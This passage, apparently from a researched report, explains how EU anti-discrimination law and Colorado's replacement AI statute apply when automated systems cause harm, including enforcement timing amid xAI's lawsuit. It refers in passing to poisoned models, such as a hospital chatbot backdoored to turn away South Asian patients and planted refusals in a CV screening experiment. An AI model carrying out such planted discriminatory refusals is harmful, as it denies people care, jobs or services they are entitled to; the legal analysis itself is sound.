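Anti-discrimination law already applies, and much of it does not depend on intent. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a practice that looks neutral but puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the organisation can justify it. The directive covers employment as well as goods and services. A hospital whose poisoned chatbot turned away South Asian patients could face a claim even though it was itself a victim of the attack. These laws protect only listed characteristics, so lawyers or gamers who were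 excluded would mostly have to rely on consumer or contract law.

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, which would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Before it took effect, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the replacement removed the duty of care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination to the state's Attorney General within 90 days.

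The new statute applies to important decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and education. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must also offer review by a trained person who can overrule the result, as far as is commercially reasonable. An applicant in Colorado who was rejected as in the CV experiment could use this right without showing discrimination. Developers must keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, and tell the organisations using their systems about material updates. Both would help an investigator work out when a refusal was planted.

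The review may come too late. Colorado's draft rules of October 2026 would have allowed 45 days for it, according to Jones Walker, and by then an employer may have filled the job. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains that, under the rules adopted on 19 November, a company that declines a review as commercially unreasonable must support that decision with specific evidence.

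The statute leaves existing discrimination law in force. Developers and the organisations that use their systems can both be liable, in proportion to their fault, and using an automated system is no defence. Neither can use a contract to make the other cover liability for its own discrimination. The statute does not mention attackers, so a court would have to decide how far a poisoned adapter reduces the blame of a company that installed it without testing it.

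Many of the services discussed earlier fall outside the new rights. The statute excludes content moderation, so it does not help people driven off a platform by false reports. It also excludes chatbots that only provide information, if they are not intended for important decisions and their terms forbid such use. Most hospitals' dealings with patients are exempt too, apart from decisions on financial assistance.

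It is also unclear when enforcement will begin. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued over the 2024 law, and an April 2026 court order, which also covers the replacement law, bars the Attorney General from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law or within 14 days after that ruling. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make the request, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) noted on 27 November that xAI might not make one. Only the Attorney General can enforce the new notice and review duties, but someone denied a job or a loan can still sue under the older discrimination laws while the case continues.
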